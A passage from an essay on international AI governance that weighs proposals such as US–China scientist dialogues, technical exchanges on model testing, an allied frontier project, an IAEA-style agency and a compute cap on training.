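- In Shanghai in July 2025, more than 20 experts, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, signed a call for red lines and for research on systems that are safe by design.
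- In London in April 2026, they warned that groups with little technical skill might have some of the cyberattack methods of states within a year. The account is in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) ("Preventing AI-driven attacks from causing widespread harm to society").

A separate, privately funded dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua has gone through 12 rounds since 2019. It produced a glossary that gives American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side. Scientists from both countries also help steer a list of research priorities hosted by Singapore. The first edition had 88 signatories from 11 countries. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes principles on human oversight and on being able to interrupt a system.

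It is hard to find a measure that either government adopted because one of these groups proposed it. Yaqi Li's China Focus essay *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) argues that the research rarely reaches policymakers. In Washington, the people who attend the dialogues mostly belong to different institutions from those who brief Congress. Even the glossary has no formal route to the US agency that writes technical standards.

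Chinese researchers have better access to their government, though this makes some Western colleagues doubt their independence. At the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Zheng Nanning, an expert who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned about loss of control, according to the newsletter report *Special Edition*. Shanghai's party secretary met Hinton and other guests before the conference (TMTPost, 2025). Premier Li Qiang told the conference that a broadly accepted global framework should come "as soon as possible" (MIRI, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, 2026). China also released an action plan with detailed safety proposals, but its implementation was unclear. Speeches, meetings and plans are easy for a government to produce, so they are weak evidence that it has changed what it does.

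The official dialogue now covers incidents and testing, which the scientists had discussed first. The scientists may have helped by giving officials ready-made ideas, but the Mythos model and the attack on Hugging Face could have put both subjects on the agenda anyway. The apparent consensus is also less independent than the number of signatures suggests. Bengio, for example, co-founded the dialogues, helps steer the Singapore list, and co-wrote both the study by Bucknall and colleagues and the plan by Abecassis and colleagues.

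### Why not trade chips for safety?

Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander (2026) also propose modest official talks in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings commentary. Technical experts from both governments would meet regularly to compare how they test AI models for the ability to carry out cyberattacks or help with weapons, and for errors that could cripple power or water systems. They would also compare ways to reduce those risks. They wouldn't discuss export controls, restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, or Chinese access to American models.

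Neither country would make its safety measures depend on the other's. MacCarthy and Schonander take the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as a model, because each government had its own reasons to keep humans in control and the two negotiated only the time and place of the announcement. They think Chris McGuire's hope for agreed limits on both countries' AI and Paul Triolo's hope for common red lines are too ambitious for now.

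Singer also opposes trading chips for safety, and he rules out any grand bargain meant to end the competition over AI. He wants the US government to consult the leading companies about what it can reveal without giving away their secrets.

The United States has good reasons not to trade chips for a Chinese promise to test models more carefully. China could drop the promise after the chips had shipped, and the United States couldn't easily take them back. Beijing also has its own reasons to stop its models from helping terrorists, so Washington might give up chips for something China would do anyway.

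But this reasoning covers only safety measures that a country would take whatever its rival did. Delaying the release of a powerful model is different, because the country that waits may lose its lead. Neither government is likely to accept such a delay without something in return. A purely technical exchange could make both countries' models somewhat safer without slowing either country down.

### Building without China

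Belfield would keep the task of building frontier models and leave China out. He calls a joint US–China project "neither feasible nor desirable" because frontier AI has far more military value than the work of CERN or ITER and because he considers the risk of theft unacceptable. The members would be the United States, allies such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, and the leading Western companies.

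His model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies pay for part of the development and get contracts and aircraft in return. Washington would make the decisions after consulting the others. The partnership would order the next generation of chips in advance, build one cluster and train one model as a pilot. If that went well, it would build larger clusters, and manufacturers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, or exclusively. The companies would have a strong reason to join, even without a ban on private training.

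Belfield compares the partnership with a private project and a purely national one. He ranks it first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a race and preventing misuse, second for security, and last for feasibility. The rankings are his own, and he doesn't weight the criteria. He also doesn't consider a US–China project, so the rankings support including allies more than they support excluding China.

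Allies would add little compute. Using Epoch AI's data on large clusters, Abecassis and colleagues report 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in the United States in October 2025 and about 79,000 in the other G7 countries, so pooling them would increase American compute by about 7%. Allies outside the G7 would add some compute, but the partners would mainly contribute money, electricity, researchers and control of the companies that make chips and chipmaking machines. Sharing the cost matters because Belfield expects it to reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

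### Building without either power

Abecassis and colleagues think mid-sized economies could build their own frontier models by sharing the large fixed cost of training. They also cite DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, which got close to the frontier while spending less than the leading developers.

A group without the United States would probably struggle to match American computing power. The European Union plans five large data centres with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. If each chip were as powerful as an H100, half a million of them would equal about 3% of the world total that Stanford HAI reported in 2026. Newer chips will be more powerful, but the Americans will have them too. The members would still need American chips, so a project meant to reduce their dependence on the United States would at first need Washington's permission to buy them.

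According to the plan, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in a country other than the United States and China. That count includes people born in Canada or France who have spent most of their careers in California. It shows how many might feel some tie to a member country, but not how many would move there. Highly cited professors also aren't necessarily the engineers who know how to train a frontier model.

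The projected cost of $6.6 billion for the leading training run of 2028 could be far too low. The same projection gives about $1.1 billion for 2026, while the plan's notes quote Anthropic's chief executive as expecting $5–10 billion. The notes also include a warning to treat these estimates with caution. Staff pay isn't included, and a company may do several such runs a year.

A group that stayed a year behind the frontier could still be useful to its members. They would have a model that no foreign government could switch off, and engineers who understood how to build one. Those engineers might later make good neutral inspectors. But if the group stopped training because it found a danger, the United States and China could keep going.

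### Would an allied project make the race worse?

If America and its allies pooled their resources, the Chinese government would have good reason to speed up its own work. Belfield himself argues that a rival with no hope of winning can accept American dominance, make a deal or threaten to escalate. Its threats might include spying and cyberattacks, or even a blockade or military strikes.

He thinks this danger would be smaller with allies than in a purely American project. Washington could hardly persuade so many governments and companies to join a surprise attack and keep it secret. The partnership could also send Beijing edited versions of its safety assessments. This may reassure Beijing a little, but the allies would have no vote. They could object or leave, but they couldn't stop an American decision. The plan also depends on continuing to deny China the best chips, which Chinese critics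 already regard as containment.

Belfield also replies that a clear lead would let the members take their time over safety. A lead does help, since a developer one week ahead can't stop for a month without falling behind. But most of the lead over China would come from American compute and chip controls, which already exist. The bigger gain might come from bringing the American companies together, because they are each other's closest competitors. That doesn't require allies, although including them might make the result more acceptable abroad.

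The allies could also lose their lead. Suppose China is seven months behind and reacts to the allied project by advancing a quarter faster than the allies. It then gains three months every year and catches up in a little over two years, even if the allies never pause. If they pause for four months, it catches up in about one year. Export controls could prevent such a speed-up, but they would give China even more reason to fear the project.

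The members might not want to give up any of their lead for safety. Governments that value staying ahead as much as Bessent does would probably agree to extra testing but refuse a long halt. The allied plan is therefore more convincing as a way to gain a few months to work on a particular safety problem than as a way to end the race.

### Should limits come before a laboratory?

A joint laboratory adds to the world's ability to build AI, but it doesn't by itself stop anyone from training a dangerous model elsewhere. People who think enforcement is the main problem therefore have reason to want common limits and inspections first. Inspectors also need to learn less about each country's methods than engineers training a model together do.

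Belfield proposes an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It would harmonise national rules, check that countries follow them and help spread the benefits of AI. Countries outside the system would lose access to the most advanced chips. He notes that the IAEA grew out of a more ambitious idea, President Eisenhower's proposal for an international bank to hold nuclear material. Governments settled for an agency that promotes peaceful uses and inspects sites.

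The nuclear example fits AI only partly. The IAEA opened in 1957, 11 years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty set the general limits that the agency now helps to enforce. Its compulsory inspections under that treaty are mainly for countries without nuclear weapons, but an AI agency would have to inspect the two strongest powers. The US–Russian arms treaties are a closer match because each side inspected the other's weapons, and Belfield suggests something similar for AI.

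Inspectors need an agreed rule to check against. A limit on training compute is easy to state, but it allows increasingly capable models as training methods improve. A limit on what models can do would address the danger more directly, but it requires tests that both governments accept. A small safety laboratory could develop those tests, which is a good reason to start one before the full inspection system exists.

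In July 2026, Finke considered how an agreement to limit frontier AI might end. He assumed that NATO's members and China had capped the compute that anyone may use to train a model, which would slow progress but not stop it. One possible condition for raising the cap, which he took from the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, is that a closely monitored global project be created. The project could train stronger models while everybody else stayed under the old limit. Its managers could spend more on safety because no competitor could legally overtake them.

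Finke rates this condition high on verification, since governments can easily see whether such a project exists. He rates it only medium on accuracy, because a project can exist without its researchers knowing how to build AI safely. He rates it low on preserving national sovereignty and on precedent. If the condition required a particular country to be a member, that country could keep the cap in force for everyone by refusing to join.

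His own recommendation is more cautious. The limit would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If the members couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit for two years or let it end. A member could leave with four months' notice if something extraordinary happened, such as a country outside the agreement catching up.

A cap would also change the bargaining over a joint laboratory. America's larger supply of chips would matter less for training, so Chinese developers might catch up, which would make equal terms easier for Washington to accept. But American officials would foresee this, so they would probably agree to the cap only if they feared an AI disaster more than losing their lead.

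| What comes first | What follows | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Technical exchange (MacCarthy and Schonander) | Perhaps a wider network, and red lines much later | There is enough time, and contact builds trust |
| Limits and inspection | A joint laboratory, if still needed | Both powers accept inspectors while they compete, and agree on what to measure |
| A cap on training (Finke; Scher and colleagues) | A global project as one way to raise it | Both already fear AI enough to slow down, and the cap holds while they build the project |
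| An allied project (Belfield) | Verified agreements with China | The lead lasts, members use it for safety, and China doesn't escalate first |
| A joint laboratory (Goldstein and Salib) | Shared control of the frontier | The two are close to level, and each contributes its best work |

Governments could combine some of these options. Experts could exchange test methods while engineers build verification tools, and neither group would have to wait for a treaty. An allied project is harder to combine with the others because it may give China a reason to refuse inspections just when the allies most want to reassure it.
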